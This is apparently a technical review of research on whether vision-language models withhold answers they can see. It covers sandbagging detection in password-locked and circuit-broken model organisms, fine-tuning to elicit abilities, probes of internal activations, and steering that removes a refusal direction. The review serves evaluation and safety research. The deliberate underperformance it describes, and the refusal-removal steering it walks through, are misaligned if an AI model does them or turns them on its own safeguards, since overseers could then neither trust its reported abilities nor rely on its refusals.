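Niyigaba and colleagues recorded the output of every attention head in a language model, the parts that move information from one word to another. They did this on 400 questions, once when the model was told to answer honestly and once when it had an incentive to answer wrongly. Heads that normally varied together did so less when the model was underperforming. The researchers switched off the heads that had lost most of these correlations.

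Switching off the selected heads raised Mistral-24B's accuracy on MMLU from 24% to 53%, while switching off the same number of random heads resulted in 22%. Across the four models in the study, switching off selected heads lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 points. Removing parts of a model can't add knowledge to it, so the increase is good evidence that Mistral-24B could have answered many of the questions it got wrong.

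Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, looked for the layer at which the decision to underperform takes effect. They made 48 test models from three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or circuit breaking. For each one they calculated a direction v at each layer, the difference between its average activations when it answered honestly and when it underperformed. During a question on which the model was underperforming, they replaced the part of the activations h that lies along v with its average honest value t:

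$$h' = h + (t - h \cdot v)\,v$$

Here v has length 1. The edit changes a single number at each word and leaves everything else in h as it was.

The researchers propose that early layers encode along v whether to underperform, and that a later layer uses this signal to determine the answer. If so, an edit should fail if it is made before the encoding is complete, because a later layer will overwrite it, or after the answer has been determined. In 28 of the 33 models that were not circuit-broken, editing one layer recovered at least 70% of the hidden ability, and the median recovery was 96%. The best layer to edit was usually close to where the researchers had predicted.

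In the 15 circuit-broken models, the edit did not work at any layer, so a tester who relied on it would have missed an ability the models had. The researchers fully restored the ability by inserting the activations that the password normally produces, but this amounts to giving the model the password. More surprisingly, the activations from a wrong password of the same form worked equally well.

Both methods need examples of the model answering honestly, which a tester may not have. Tan and colleagues got these examples by using the password or an honest instruction. Niyigaba and colleagues showed that prefilled answers can replace honest ones when the password is unknown. Prefilled answers might also work for a VLM that refuses, if prefilling gets it to answer some of the questions.

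### What carries over to images?

All of these experiments used text, and most of the models gave bad answers instead of openly refusing. Open refusals may be easier to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues cite four earlier studies in which small amounts of fine-tuning undid the safety training of language models. They point out that in such cases it isn't always clear whether the fine-tuning uncovered an existing ability or restored a lost one. Researchers could settle this for images by password-locking a VLM known to recognise landmarks and checking which kinds of training get it to name them again.

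A VLM also has more places where an ability can be missing. The encoder may not register a detail, the connector may lose it, or the language model may fail to use it. Fine-tuning may leave some of these parts unchanged, as *Distributed LLMs and Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes. A tester who trains only one part learns only whether changing that part helps.

Two studies trained parts of a model separately and got opposite results. *Position* (2025) tested whether models could read words made of many small pictures, which people can read by viewing the whole image from a distance. Fifteen models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, read none of them on the first try. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav, 2025) gave models six pictures that followed an unstated rule and six that broke it, and asked which group a new picture belonged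 to. The table shows the accuracy of one model from each study after training.

| Part trained | Hidden words (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | Picture rules (Phi-3.5-vision) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 59.0% |
| Encoder only | 86.7% | not reported |
| Connector only | 0% | 90.2% |
| Language model only | 0% | 92.4% |
| Encoder and language model | not reported | 92.2% |
| All three | 90.0% | not reported |

On the hidden-words task, a tester who had trained only the language model would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that the whole system could not do the task. Training the encoder solved it, but the improvement did not carry over to new tasks with a different visual style. The training therefore probably taught the encoder to read this kind of picture rather than uncovering a general ability. Testing on different content was essential because the high score alone would not have shown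 this.

The untrained model still had some ability to read the words. Its accuracy rose when the researchers shrank the images, which blurs the small pictures into letters. Before fine-tuning a model on images it fails to describe, a tester should try simpler changes such as resizing them.

Handling the picture rules looks more like an ability that Phi already had. Training its encoder as well as its language model brought no further gain, so the encoder was already supplying enough information. Even without training, Phi's accuracy rose from 59% to 79% when the researchers arranged the pictures differently in the prompt. It reached 94% when they left the model's weights alone and only added a short sequence of learned vectors after the question. These vectors cannot change how the model represents the images. However, the training set had 500 examples, which is enough to teach something.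 On a harder set of rules about people using objects, the added vectors raised accuracy only from 52% to 63%, while changing the weights raised it to 79%. Vompa and colleagues take this as a sign that the first task needed only a prompt to activate existing skills, while the second needed new learning.

These results suggest that a tester fine-tuning a VLM that refuses should first train only the language model, leaving the encoder unchanged. If the VLM then answers new questions correctly, the encoder was already supplying the necessary detail, and the training removed the refusal or taught the language model to use that detail. If the answers are still wrong, the tester can train the encoder next.

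This approach is limited because the encoder and the language model don't work entirely independently. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) disabled the attention mechanism in the encoder, the language model or both in three VLMs, and found that the language model can make up for some weaknesses in what the encoder supplies. If training only the language model succeeds, it may therefore be because the language model learned to get more out of poor information. As with rewording and prefilling, a no-image control is also necessary, because fine-tuning can teach a model to guess better from the text of the questions.

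### Helpful-only models and access to fine-tuning

Instead of training a refusing model to answer again, a developer can keep a helpful-only version, which never learned to refuse, and give both versions the same photographs. If the helpful-only version names landmarks that the released version refuses to name, the ability came from the developer's ordinary training, not from examples of landmark names added for the test. But the two versions have different weights, and refusal training might have weakened the ability as well as discouraging its use. The helpful-only version is therefore better evidence of what the developer's methods can produce than of what the released model could do.

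A model that never refuses may still underperform. The blue team in the auditing game trained its models to give helpful answers to harmful requests, which is close to making them helpful-only. Refusals fell almost to zero, but Cedar and Oak recovered none of their hidden abilities, and scores on most tests dropped. Taylor and colleagues note that similar training did recover hidden abilities in earlier work, including *The Elicitation Game*, often with training examples much closer to the test questions. They also warn that penalising only open refusals might accidentally teach a model to underperform quietly instead. A low score from a helpful-only model therefore doesn't prove inability. The developer can check the score by fine-tuning that model on a few correct answers.

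Only the developer of a closed model can make a helpful-only version of it, and outside testers can use that version only if the developer lets them. With open weights, anyone with enough computing power can train away the refusals, choose which parts of the model to train, and repeat the training on a comparison model.

Outside testers may be able to fine-tune a closed model through its vendor's service, but the vendor sets the conditions. Testers need to know which parts of the model the service trains, since a service that leaves the encoder frozen can't show whether better vision would help. They also need to know whether it accepts the images in question. If it rejects photographs of people, they can use it to study refusals about landmarks but not about faces. And if the vendor's filters still check the fine-tuned model's replies, testers may mistake a blocked answer for a failure of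 the training.

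## Can the answer be read from the model's internal activations?

In probing, the tester records a model's activations while it refuses and checks whether a simple classifier can find the answer in them. Unlike rewording, prefilling and fine-tuning, this doesn't try to make the model answer. Researchers have used probes to find where vision-language models lose information about an image, and whether the models detect that an image is missing. No published study appears to have used a probe to read a specific answer that a model withheld about an image.

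### How a linear probe works

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish photographs of Stonehenge from photographs of other stone circles. The tester gives the model several hundred photographs of both kinds and records the activations at one layer, for example at the last word of the question. Each photograph yields a vector h, which in a model with 7 billion parameters might contain 3,584 numbers. The probe turns this vector into a probability p that the photograph shows Stonehenge:

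$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here w is a list with one weight for each number in h, b is a single number, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until p is close to 1 for Stonehenge and close to 0 for the other circles. The model doesn't change. If there are more than two answers, the probe has a separate w and b for each one and picks the answer with the highest score.

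The tester then tries the probe on new photographs. A probe with 3,584 weights can almost always sort its training photographs perfectly when there are fewer photographs than weights, even if the labels are random. Only its accuracy on new photographs shows that the activations contain a real pattern.

Researchers prefer linear probes because a weighted sum can compute little beyond what the activations already encode. They can also fit separate probes to the encoder, the projector and each layer of the language model to see where probe accuracy falls.

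### Where a VLM loses information

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to the outputs of the encoder, the projector and the language model in open models released between 2021 and 2024. They compared the probes' results with the models' written answers to multiple-choice questions. The table shows the percentage correct for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5.

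| Task | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Language-model probe | Written answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 | 6.6 |
| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 6.6 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 6.6 |
| Counting up to four | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 25 |
| Relative position | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 25 |

For birds and dogs, most of the loss comes after the projector. The encoder separates the species well, but the language model's output does not reflect this. Chandhok and colleagues blame the training stage that joins the projector to the language model, since only 0.17% of LLaVA's examples in that stage concerned dog breeds. When the language model in the related LLaVA-NeXT grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters, accuracy on dog breeds rose from 31% to 49.4%, but a probe on the larger version's projector still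 scored 86.9%.

Information is decodable if an outside classifier can extract it from the model's activations, and usable if the model can draw on it for its own reply. LLaVA named birds wrongly even though a probe on its encoder identified them. No rule forbade it to name birds, so its wrong answers are a case of inability. Similarly, if a tester finds that the encoder distinguishes a landmark the model refuses to name, this shows only that the information is decodable. The model might still give the wrong name if it tried.

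A probe on the language model's output is closer to the reply and can reveal a failure in the last step. InstructBLIP named 70% of everyday objects correctly in its written answers, but a probe on its output scored 95%. The researchers suggest that the model had captured the answer but could not put it into words.

### What the layers encode and what the model answers

Shahgir and colleagues avoided one weakness of probes by not training a classifier. Their matching tasks used faces, shapes and marked points on objects, always with four options. For each layer of the language model, they measured how similar the activations for the marked region were to those for each option. They counted the readout as correct if the right option was the most similar.

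The table compares the best layer of Qwen3-VL-8B with the better of its two written answers, one given directly and one after step-by-step reasoning. Guessing would score 25%.

| What the model had to match | Written answer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Object parts with a common name, such as a pedal | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Object parts without one | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Faces of celebrities the model could name | 85.2 | 92.8 |
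| Artificial faces | 65.7 | 74.1 |
| Common shapes, such as a star | 99.9 | 100 |
| Invented squiggles | 57.1 | 86.1 |

The activations usually contained more information than the model used, and in almost every comparison the gap was wider for things without names. The readout had some advantages over the model, because it compared exactly the right regions and the researchers chose the layer that gave the most correct answers. These advantages are unlikely to explain the 29-point gap on squiggles, since the gap almost disappeared on common shapes.

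Larger models made better use of similar information. For object parts with names, the best layer scored about 69% in the versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, while the accuracy of the written answers rose with model size from 57.4% to 65.3%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 pairs of pictures raised the share of new squiggles that the smallest version matched from 28.8% to 98.7%. It also matched 99% of simple mazes, which were not in its training data. The training had taught it to compare shapes, and it could do this with other kinds of picture.

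#### Reading names without supplying them

The same study used the logit lens, which feeds the activations from a middle layer directly into the part of the model that normally turns the last layer into words. When Gemma-3-12B processed a picture of a star, the first 30 or so layers gave unrelated words such as "and". The next few gave "triangle" and "pointed", and about layer 34 gave "star". For a photograph of a singer, the late layers gave "Jungkook" and then "BTS", his band.

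This is a promising way to study refusals because the tester supplies no names. If a model that refused to identify a singer produced "Jungkook" in its late layers, the name must have come from the model. Shahgir and colleagues ran the experiment on models that did not refuse to name faces, so it is unclear whether the name would appear during a refusal.

Words decoded from the model's activations can also mislead. An invented shape produced "legs", which described nothing in the picture. A missing name would also be weak evidence of inability, because the part of the model that produces words was trained to decode only the last layer and may decode earlier ones incorrectly.

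### Does the model register that the image is missing?

A model that declines because it cannot make out the image should at least detect that something is wrong with the image. Hong and Quan (2026) tested this in *To See or To Please* by replacing photographs with a plain black picture. They gave nine open VLMs 1,000 questions each and used three measurements to sort the resulting 9,000 model-question pairs into four types.

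The first measurement is how much more probable a statement such as "The image is completely black" becomes when the photograph disappears:

$$\mathrm{LAD} = \max_{a}\,\big[S(a \mid x_{\text{black}}, q) - S(a \mid x_{\text{photo}}, q)\big]$$

Here q is the question, a is one of several prepared statements, and S is the average log-probability the model gives each token of a. The researchers counted the black picture as registered if LAD exceeded 1.5, meaning that the statement's tokens became, on average, about 4.5 times as probable. The second measurement is how much the black picture shifts the model's probabilities for the words of its reply. The third is whether the model then answers the question or declines.

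| Type | Registers the black picture | Word probabilities shift | Reply to the black picture | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual Blindness | No | not considered | not considered | 5.6% |
| Language Shortcut | Yes | Little | not considered | 18.6% |
| Visual Sycophancy | Yes | A lot | Invents an answer | 28.1% |
| Robust Refusal | Yes | A lot | Declines, or states that the picture is blank | 47.8% |

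"Robust Refusal" means that the model correctly declined to answer when the photograph was gone, not that it refused to describe the photograph. The two Qwen3-VL models did this for 93% and 98% of the questions, but they answered about 75% of the same questions correctly when they had the photographs. These are evidence-based refusals, and they don't show how often a model withholds an answer that it can see.

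Hong and Quan also fitted a probe at every layer to distinguish black pictures from photographs. At each model's best layer, the probe was at least 99% accurate in all nine models, yet the models invented answers to between 1.1% and 99.4% of the questions about black pictures. Molmo2-4B had the highest rate. The researchers put 43% of its pairs under Perceptual Blindness, which they describe as a failure of the encoder, but their probe separated the two kinds of picture almost perfectly in that model. The difference could be read from the model's activations but apparently had little effect on what it wrote.

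The paper claims only that the probe shows the model registers a missing image, not that the activations contain the answer when the image is there. It also corrects a serious mistake in its earlier versions, which determined whether a model had declined by comparing the probability of its reply with that of a prepared refusal. A model's own reply is nearly always more probable than a prepared sentence, even when that reply is a refusal. As a result, 4,299 open refusals were misclassified as Visual Sycophancy, an error that reading the replies would have prevented. The correction cut that type from 75.9% of pairs to 28.1% and raised Robust Refusal from zero to 47.8%.

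Reading the replies is not always enough. Two human annotators examined a sample of the pairs and agreed that 20 of the 25 replies in the corrected Visual Sycophancy group gave no hint that the picture was blank.

### Probabilities for the first word

In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found useful information in the last step of the computation, where the model scores every possible first token of its reply (about 32,000 tokens for LLaVA). They trained a linear classifier on these scores to predict whether a question was unanswerable, harmful or based on a false description of the image.

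For unanswerable questions, the researchers used photographs taken by blind people, who had asked a question about each one. The classifier correctly labeled 83.3% of 4,319 questions as answerable or unanswerable, while always choosing "answerable" would have scored about 68%. Accuracy fell when they used the scores for later words instead, possibly because each word the model writes commits it further to its reply. The same information became readable in the language model's internal activations after about ten layers.

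Some of this "hidden knowledge" was also present in CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into vectors and supplies LLaVA's encoder. The researchers fitted the same kind of classifier to CLIP, and the table shows the percentage of questions that each version classified correctly.

| What the classifier received | Unanswerable questions | Harmful requests | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
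| LLaVA's first-word scores | 83.3 | 90.1 | 92.4 |
| CLIP, picture and text | 80.5 | 87.1 | 82.8 |
| CLIP, text only | 71.9 | 89.8 | 84.8 |
| CLIP, picture only | 76.2 | 76.8 | 50.3 |

The text alone was enough to tell whether a question described a picture falsely in 84.8% of cases, which should be impossible without the picture. The wording of many of these questions must have revealed the answer. Harmful requests also contained telltale phrases such as "without leaving a trace". A tester therefore needs to fit the same probe to the question alone and to the image alone before concluding that the model has the knowledge.

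Zhao and colleagues also used the classifier to make models refuse. When the classifier flagged a question as based on a false description, they started the model's reply with an apology ending in "because" and let the model finish the sentence. Asked about green teddy bears on a sled, MiniGPT-4 finished it by saying that no image had been provided, which was false.

Most of these probes detect whether the model should answer or whether it will, not what the answer is. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) likewise found that deep layers clearly separate answerable from unanswerable questions, even though this signal fails to guide the reply. When Zhang and colleagues attached blank images to text requests, they could see the effect on refusals in the activations of three of five VLMs before the reply began, but this signal was also about refusing. Gupta and Chakraborty found that replies that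 abstain still depend on the image, but this doesn't establish that the answer was available.

Zhao and colleagues tried to read answers from LLaVA's first-word scores in one experiment, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. LLaVA named the right category for 57.1% of the photographs, and a classifier fitted to the scores got 67.6% right. But the classifier had seen 16 labelled photographs from each category, so some of the improvement may have come from those examples.

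### Why a successful probe can mislead

The ImageNet result illustrates a general problem with probes, which may learn the task from their labels. If a tester fits a probe to photographs labeled "Stonehenge", for example, the tester has supplied the name. If the probe succeeds, the model's activations for Stonehenge differ from those for other monuments, but the model may never have learned what Stonehenge is called.

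Chandhok and colleagues used a common control for this problem. They shuffled the labels at random and refitted the probes, and accuracy fell to around chance or below. On LLaVA-NeXT's encoder, for example, the probe for dog breeds scored 4.7%. This helps to rule out mistakes such as using the same photographs for fitting and testing. But no probe could predict randomly shuffled labels for new photographs, however much it was able to learn, so we can learn little from the control about how much of the real task the probe learned from its labels.

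A stricter control is to fit a second probe to arbitrary labels. Suppose a probe classifies landmarks as European or not, and gets 90% right on new photographs of the landmarks it was fitted to. The tester then splits the same landmarks into two random groups and fits a second probe to predict the group. If the second probe scores 88%, the activations probably encode little more than which landmark is shown, and the first probe learned from its labels which ones are European. If the second probe scores 55%, the activations probably contain some information about location.

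The tester can also test the probe on landmarks that were not in its training set. A probe that has memorised where each landmark belongs will do no better than chance on these. One that still succeeds is using a more general signal, although this might be a visible clue such as the style of a building.

None of these controls shows that the model can use the information. The tester needs behavioural evidence for that, such as the model's rapid improvement on squiggles after training, or a change in its reply when someone alters its activations.

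### Why a failed probe does not show absence

A probe may fail because it was applied to the wrong layer or word, or trained on too few examples. The information may also be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that detect whether a statement is true from a language model's early and middle layers, but not from later ones, where the information is either gone or no longer linearly separable.

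A probe can miss information that a model uses in its answers. *Response Wide Shut?* reports a test in which models had to decide whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the encoder probe scored 50.5% and the written answers scored 74%. A similar language model without the pictures scored 25.6%, barely above chance, so the written answers must have relied on the pictures. Since the language model receives the picture only through the encoder, the encoder's output must have contained more information about position than the probe found.

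Chandhok and colleagues attribute the low probe score to weak encoders, but the probe's design is probably also responsible. The probe received the average of a picture's patch vectors, and averaging removes much of the information about where each patch was. The language model received the vectors separately.

Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget selected facts, gives another example from text. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) points out that a model can fail every multiple-choice question about a fact while the fact remains fully decodable from its activations by another method. The study trained a small decoder at each layer to write out the answer, rather than a classifier to pick an option. These decoders recovered information that the model no longer expressed.

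#### Rebuilding a picture and reading what it shows

*Do You Remember?* (Yu, Zheng and Yu, July 2026) reported that a language model's activations contained almost no recoverable information about an image. The researchers converted pictures of faces into 1,024 codes each and trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to write skin analyses from the codes. They then trained an image generator to rebuild the faces. It produced clear faces from the codes before they entered the language model, but only noise from the language model's activations. The researchers concluded that the model understands a picture without remembering it.

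The answer to a question about a picture may be readable from the model's activations even if the picture cannot be rebuilt from them. Each of the 1,024 codes was one of 16,384 possibilities, or 14 bits, so a whole picture took up 14,336 bits. Picking one landmark out of 1,024 takes only 10 bits, so a model could discard nearly everything about a photograph of Stonehenge and still retain the name.

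The study is also weaker evidence than its conclusion suggests. Other methods might succeed where this one image generator failed, and Yu and colleagues accept that a small visual signal may survive. How well the model understood the pictures is also uncertain. The researchers judged the analyses by features such as length, structure and terminology, which hardly changed when they cut the training examples from 1,000 to 50. They attribute this to what the language model already knew about skin, so the analyses may have depended little on the individual faces.

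### How to read a withheld answer

A decisive experiment would train a probe on questions the model answers and test it on questions the model refuses.

1. The tester writes questions about landmarks with four options each, and puts the correct name at a random letter.
2. The tester fits a probe to predict the correct letter from the model's activations, using only questions the model answers correctly. Because the letters are random, the probe cannot learn them from the look of a monument. It has to read the model's own choice.
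3. To check that the probe works during a refusal, the tester takes other questions the model can answer and adds an instruction to withhold the answer.
4. The tester applies the probe to questions the model refuses without such an instruction, about landmarks that were absent from the training set.
5. The tester repeats the last step without the photographs.

Suppose the probe finds the correct letter for 85% of new questions that the model answers and 80% of those it withholds on instruction. If the probe also finds the letter for 75% of the questions the model refuses without being told to, but only 30% when the photographs are removed, the model had worked out most of the answers it withheld. If the probe scores 28% even with the photographs, the model probably had not worked them out, because the same probe could read answers during the instructed refusals. Even then, learned refusals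 might stop the model before it connects the picture with a letter, and testing the probe on a password-locked VLM would help to settle whether they do. Testing it on a model known to lack the ability, as InternVL3.5 largely does for celebrity faces, would show how well the probe can score when the ability is absent.

Two studies of text models resemble parts of this design. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B questions with two options and told it to withhold the answer for safety reasons. The model never answered, but a linear probe identified the correct letter on every prompt held out from fitting. Probes were just as accurate on ordinary tasks that the model performed well, so a probe's score alone cannot show whether a model will use what it encodes. Liu and colleagues both fitted and tested the probe on refusals that came from an instruction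 rather than from training.

In the other study, *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) did go from answers to refusals, by fitting probes to base models, which have not yet learned to refuse, and applying them to the versions that had. They asked for numbers such as the average IQ of people in a given occupation. Such questions have no reliable answers, so they checked whether the probe could predict what the refusing model would reply once they had bypassed its refusal.

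For many questions about countries and occupations, these probes predicted the replies about as well as probes fitted to the refusing model. They often did worse for politicians and invented names. The predictions also matched how the refusing models ranked occupations when the models were made to compare two at a time, which suggests that the models could use the information. But Shrivastava and Holtzman recorded the activations while the models read a harmless sentence about each country or occupation, not while they were refusing. A probe could also have predicted some of the numbers from related information, such as a country's wealth.

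Reading first-word probabilities requires less access than reading activations, but more than many companies provide. Hong and Quan left closed models out of their study because their measurements need the score of every possible token at each step.

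## Does suppressing the refusal signal bring back correct answers?

Suppressing the refusal signal sometimes brings back correct answers. In August 2026, Gupta and Chakraborty published a test in which they made three VLMs abstain by telling them to be cautious, then altered the models' activations so that they answered more often. On one benchmark, 78% of Qwen3-VL's additional answers were right, but on another they were no more accurate than a coin flip.

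### How steering tests a refusal

Steering changes a model's activations instead of only reading them, so it can show whether they influence what the model writes. To test a refusal, the tester computes the refusal direction r and subtracts a multiple of it while the model processes a new question:

$$r = \mu_{\text{refuse}} - \mu_{\text{answer}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha r$$

Here h is the vector of activations at one layer, each μ is an average of such vectors, and α sets the strength. If α is 1, the subtraction moves the average refusing activations exactly onto the average answering ones. It also shifts the activations for questions that the model would have answered anyway, which may spoil some of those answers. Another version, called projection, removes whatever part of h lies along r, whether that part is large or small:

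$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

The refusal direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a study of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The researchers compared activations for harmful and harmless text requests and found one direction in each model that strongly affected refusals. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

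Steering, like the edits to a model's computation described earlier, is very unlikely to teach the model the answers, because a single vector cannot contain the names of 200 different landmarks. This argument is weaker for yes/no questions, because a fixed vector could make a model answer "yes" more often, and some of those answers would be right by luck.

A tester should also check that adding the direction makes the model refuse questions it normally answers, and that removing it stops the model from refusing questions it normally refuses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does both with text questions. It is also useful to run the test with a random vector of the same size.

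### Three models told to be cautious

Gupta and Chakraborty tested Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B and Phi-3-Vision on 2,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. VQA-v2 has varied questions about everyday photographs, GQA's questions focus on how objects in a picture relate to each other, and POPE's cover whether a particular object is present.

Each model answered every question under a plain instruction and under a cautious one. The cautious instruction told the model to answer only when the evidence was clearly visible and otherwise to reply that it could not determine the answer from the image.

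Under the plain instruction, Qwen and LLaVA never abstained and Phi abstained on 4 to 7% of questions. Under the cautious instruction, Qwen abstained on 28 to 56%, Phi on 36 to 44% and LLaVA on 3 to 13%. For example, when asked the colour of a bench, Phi answered "Brown" under the plain instruction and "I am sorry, I can't assist with that" under the cautious one.

The researchers computed the refusal direction from the activations at the first word of each reply to the cautious instruction. They subtracted this direction with α = 1 and left the cautious instruction in place. The table shows the results as percentages of all questions.

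| Model | Benchmark | Abstained before steering | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | VQA-v2 | 32 | 63 → 81 | 5 → 10 |
| Qwen3-VL | GQA | 28 | 53 → 63 | 19 → 32 |
| Qwen3-VL | POPE | 56 | 41 → 68 | 3 → 33 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | VQA-v2 | 13 | 78 → 81 | 9 → 10 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | GQA | 3 | 73 → 75 | 24 → 24 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | POPE | 4 | 81 → 86 | 14 → 13 |
| Phi-3-Vision | VQA-v2 | 44 | 34 → 39 | 22 → 28 |
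| Phi-3-Vision | GQA | 40 | 33 → 45 | 27 → 25 |
| Phi-3-Vision | POPE | 36 | 55 → 85 | 9 → 5 |

On VQA-v2, Qwen's abstentions fell from 32% to 9%. Correct answers rose by 18 points and wrong ones by 5, so about 78% of the added answers were correct. Blind guessing would rarely do so well on open questions, but VQA-v2 also includes yes/no questions. A no-image control would have shown how many of the 18 points came from guesses.

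Suppressing the refusal signal reduced Qwen's abstentions on POPE from 56% to 1%. Correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, so only 47% of the additional answers were right, where random guessing would get about half right. On GQA, 43% of the additional answers were right, but this result is harder to judge because the questions have different numbers of plausible answers.

Qwen had been much more accurate on the questions it answered before steering, getting 93% right on VQA-v2, 74% on GQA and 93% on POPE. It seems to have abstained mainly on questions it was more likely to get wrong. The cautious instruction therefore partly worked, and the abstentions included some questions that Qwen could have answered correctly and some that it couldn't.

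#### What the totals hide

These calculations use net changes, so they assume that steering didn't alter the earlier answers. The POPE totals would be roughly the same if steering made Qwen answer another 55% of the questions, 40 points of them right and 15 wrong, but also turned about 14 points of previously correct answers into wrong ones. In that case, Qwen would have been withholding many correct answers. Gupta and Chakraborty could settle this by reporting Qwen's response to each question before and after steering.

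Steering can change more than whether a model answers. On POPE, Phi's abstentions fell by 26 points, its correct answers rose by 30 and its wrong answers fell by 4, so Phi must have changed its reply to some questions it had answered wrongly. LLaVA rarely abstained before steering, so its results are weak evidence either way.

Small errors in the totals also matter when the changes are small. Qwen's figures for POPE add up to 102% after steering, and LLaVA's add up to 99% before steering. Rounding could explain the 99%, but three rounded figures cannot add up to 102% if each reply has exactly one label.

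Another problem with POPE is that some of the 56% may have been answers rather than abstentions. In all the paper's examples, Qwen abstained with the words "Not visible". In reply to "Is there a car in the image?", this may simply mean no, which is what Qwen had answered under the plain instruction. Subtracting a direction computed from such replies might also push the model towards "yes", which would be wrong whenever the object was absent. Separate error rates for "yes" and "no" answers would test this explanation.

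The paper gives the models' abstention rates under the plain instruction but not their accuracy. That accuracy could have shown how much ability there was to recover, as the score with the password does for a password-locked model. Steering brought Qwen to 81% on VQA-v2, which would be nearly full recovery if it got 82% right under the plain instruction, but would leave a substantial part of its ability hidden if it got 95% right.

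#### Caution is different from a forbidden topic

Gupta and Chakraborty's "safety-constrained" condition told the models to abstain when the image did not clearly support an answer. It did not forbid any subject, and the questions were about things like benches, buses and forks. The experiment therefore tested how models respond to a demand for caution. A model trained never to name a face might refuse by a different mechanism, and subtracting a direction computed from cautious replies might not affect that mechanism.

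Some abstentions were also what the cautious instruction asked for. When asked where the animals in a photograph live, Qwen answered "In the zoo" under the plain instruction and "Not visible" under the cautious one. A photograph may suggest a zoo without showing where the animals live, so the cautious reply is defensible even if the benchmark counts "zoo" as correct.

### Does the image still matter while the model abstains?

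Before steering the models, Gupta and Chakraborty tried to find out whether abstaining models were still using the image. They took the first token of each reply and measured how its logit changed when they blurred the picture heavily. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. For each layer l, the visual influence score is

$$V_l = z_l^{\text{clean}} - z_l^{\text{corrupt}}$$

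where z is the logit of the same token, first with the original image and then with the blurred one. The score stayed above zero for abstentions as well as for answers, and the researchers conclude that the models could still see the answer while refusing to give it.

This conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. When a model replies "Not visible", the first token is probably "Not", so the score measures how much the image affects the start of the refusal. It does not show whether the model had worked out the answer, for example that a bench was brown. A model could decline because it registers that the bench is in shadow. Its refusal would then depend on the image even though it had no answer to withhold.

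The logits are also hard to interpret. Adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a positive score could just mean that blurring lowers logits in general.

A better test would track the answer that the model gave under the plain instruction, which the researchers already had. While Phi was declining to name the colour of the bench, they could have compared the score of "Brown" with the scores of other colours. If "Brown" scored higher than "Green" and "Red" with the clear picture but not with the blurred one, this would be good evidence that the model had the answer.

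The paper is not entirely consistent even about whether the image kept its influence. The main text describes the influence as preserved throughout, but the captions of two appendix figures describe it as weaker in the deeper layers when Qwen and LLaVA abstained.

The researchers also checked whether the models abstained because they were uncertain. They measured the gap between the two most likely next tokens and how widely the model spread its probability over all tokens. Both measures were similar for answers and abstentions. But this does not rule out uncertainty about the answer, because a model can assign high probability to "Not" as the first word of its reply without being able to tell what colour the bench is.

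### Missing controls

Gupta and Chakraborty did not steer with random vectors. As a partial substitute, they added the refusal direction as well as subtracting it. Adding it raised abstentions for every model on every benchmark, by 9 to 13 points for Qwen and 2 to 6 points for the others. Steering also had more effect in later layers. A change that merely disrupted the models would be unlikely to raise abstentions when added and lower them when subtracted, so the refusal direction is probably related to abstaining. But without random vectors of the same size for comparison, it's unclear how much of the change in correct and wrong answers was specific to that direction.

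Other studies, including that of Suresh and colleagues, have used this control. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, used random vectors to study images that get VLMs to comply with harmful requests. To bring refusals back, they subtracted the average change that an image makes to a model's activations. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised refusals from 15.9% to 61.9% of the test requests, while subtracting random vectors of the same size left the rate at 15.9%. Across three layers in each of five models, subtracting the average change had a clearly larger effect than subtracting random vectors in 13 of 15 cases.

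#### Borrowing a direction from another model

Gupta and Chakraborty write that they estimated the refusal directions once, from Qwen's activations on VQA-v2, and then applied them "across different evaluation settings". They don't say whether these settings included the other models or only the other benchmarks. It is plausible that they were only the other benchmarks, since the paper elsewhere describes directions in all three models.

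If they did use Qwen's direction in LLaVA and Phi, the results would be hard to explain. Two models can have activations of different lengths, in which case a vector from one can't be subtracted from the other. Even when the lengths match, there's no reason for the same position in the vector to mean the same thing in both models. Yin and colleagues had one pair of models with matching lengths, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B. Their directions for the two models were almost at right angles, and neither worked in the other model. This evidence is indirect because those were image directions, not refusal directions, but a tester should still compute a new refusal direction for each model.

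#### Counting abstentions by keyword

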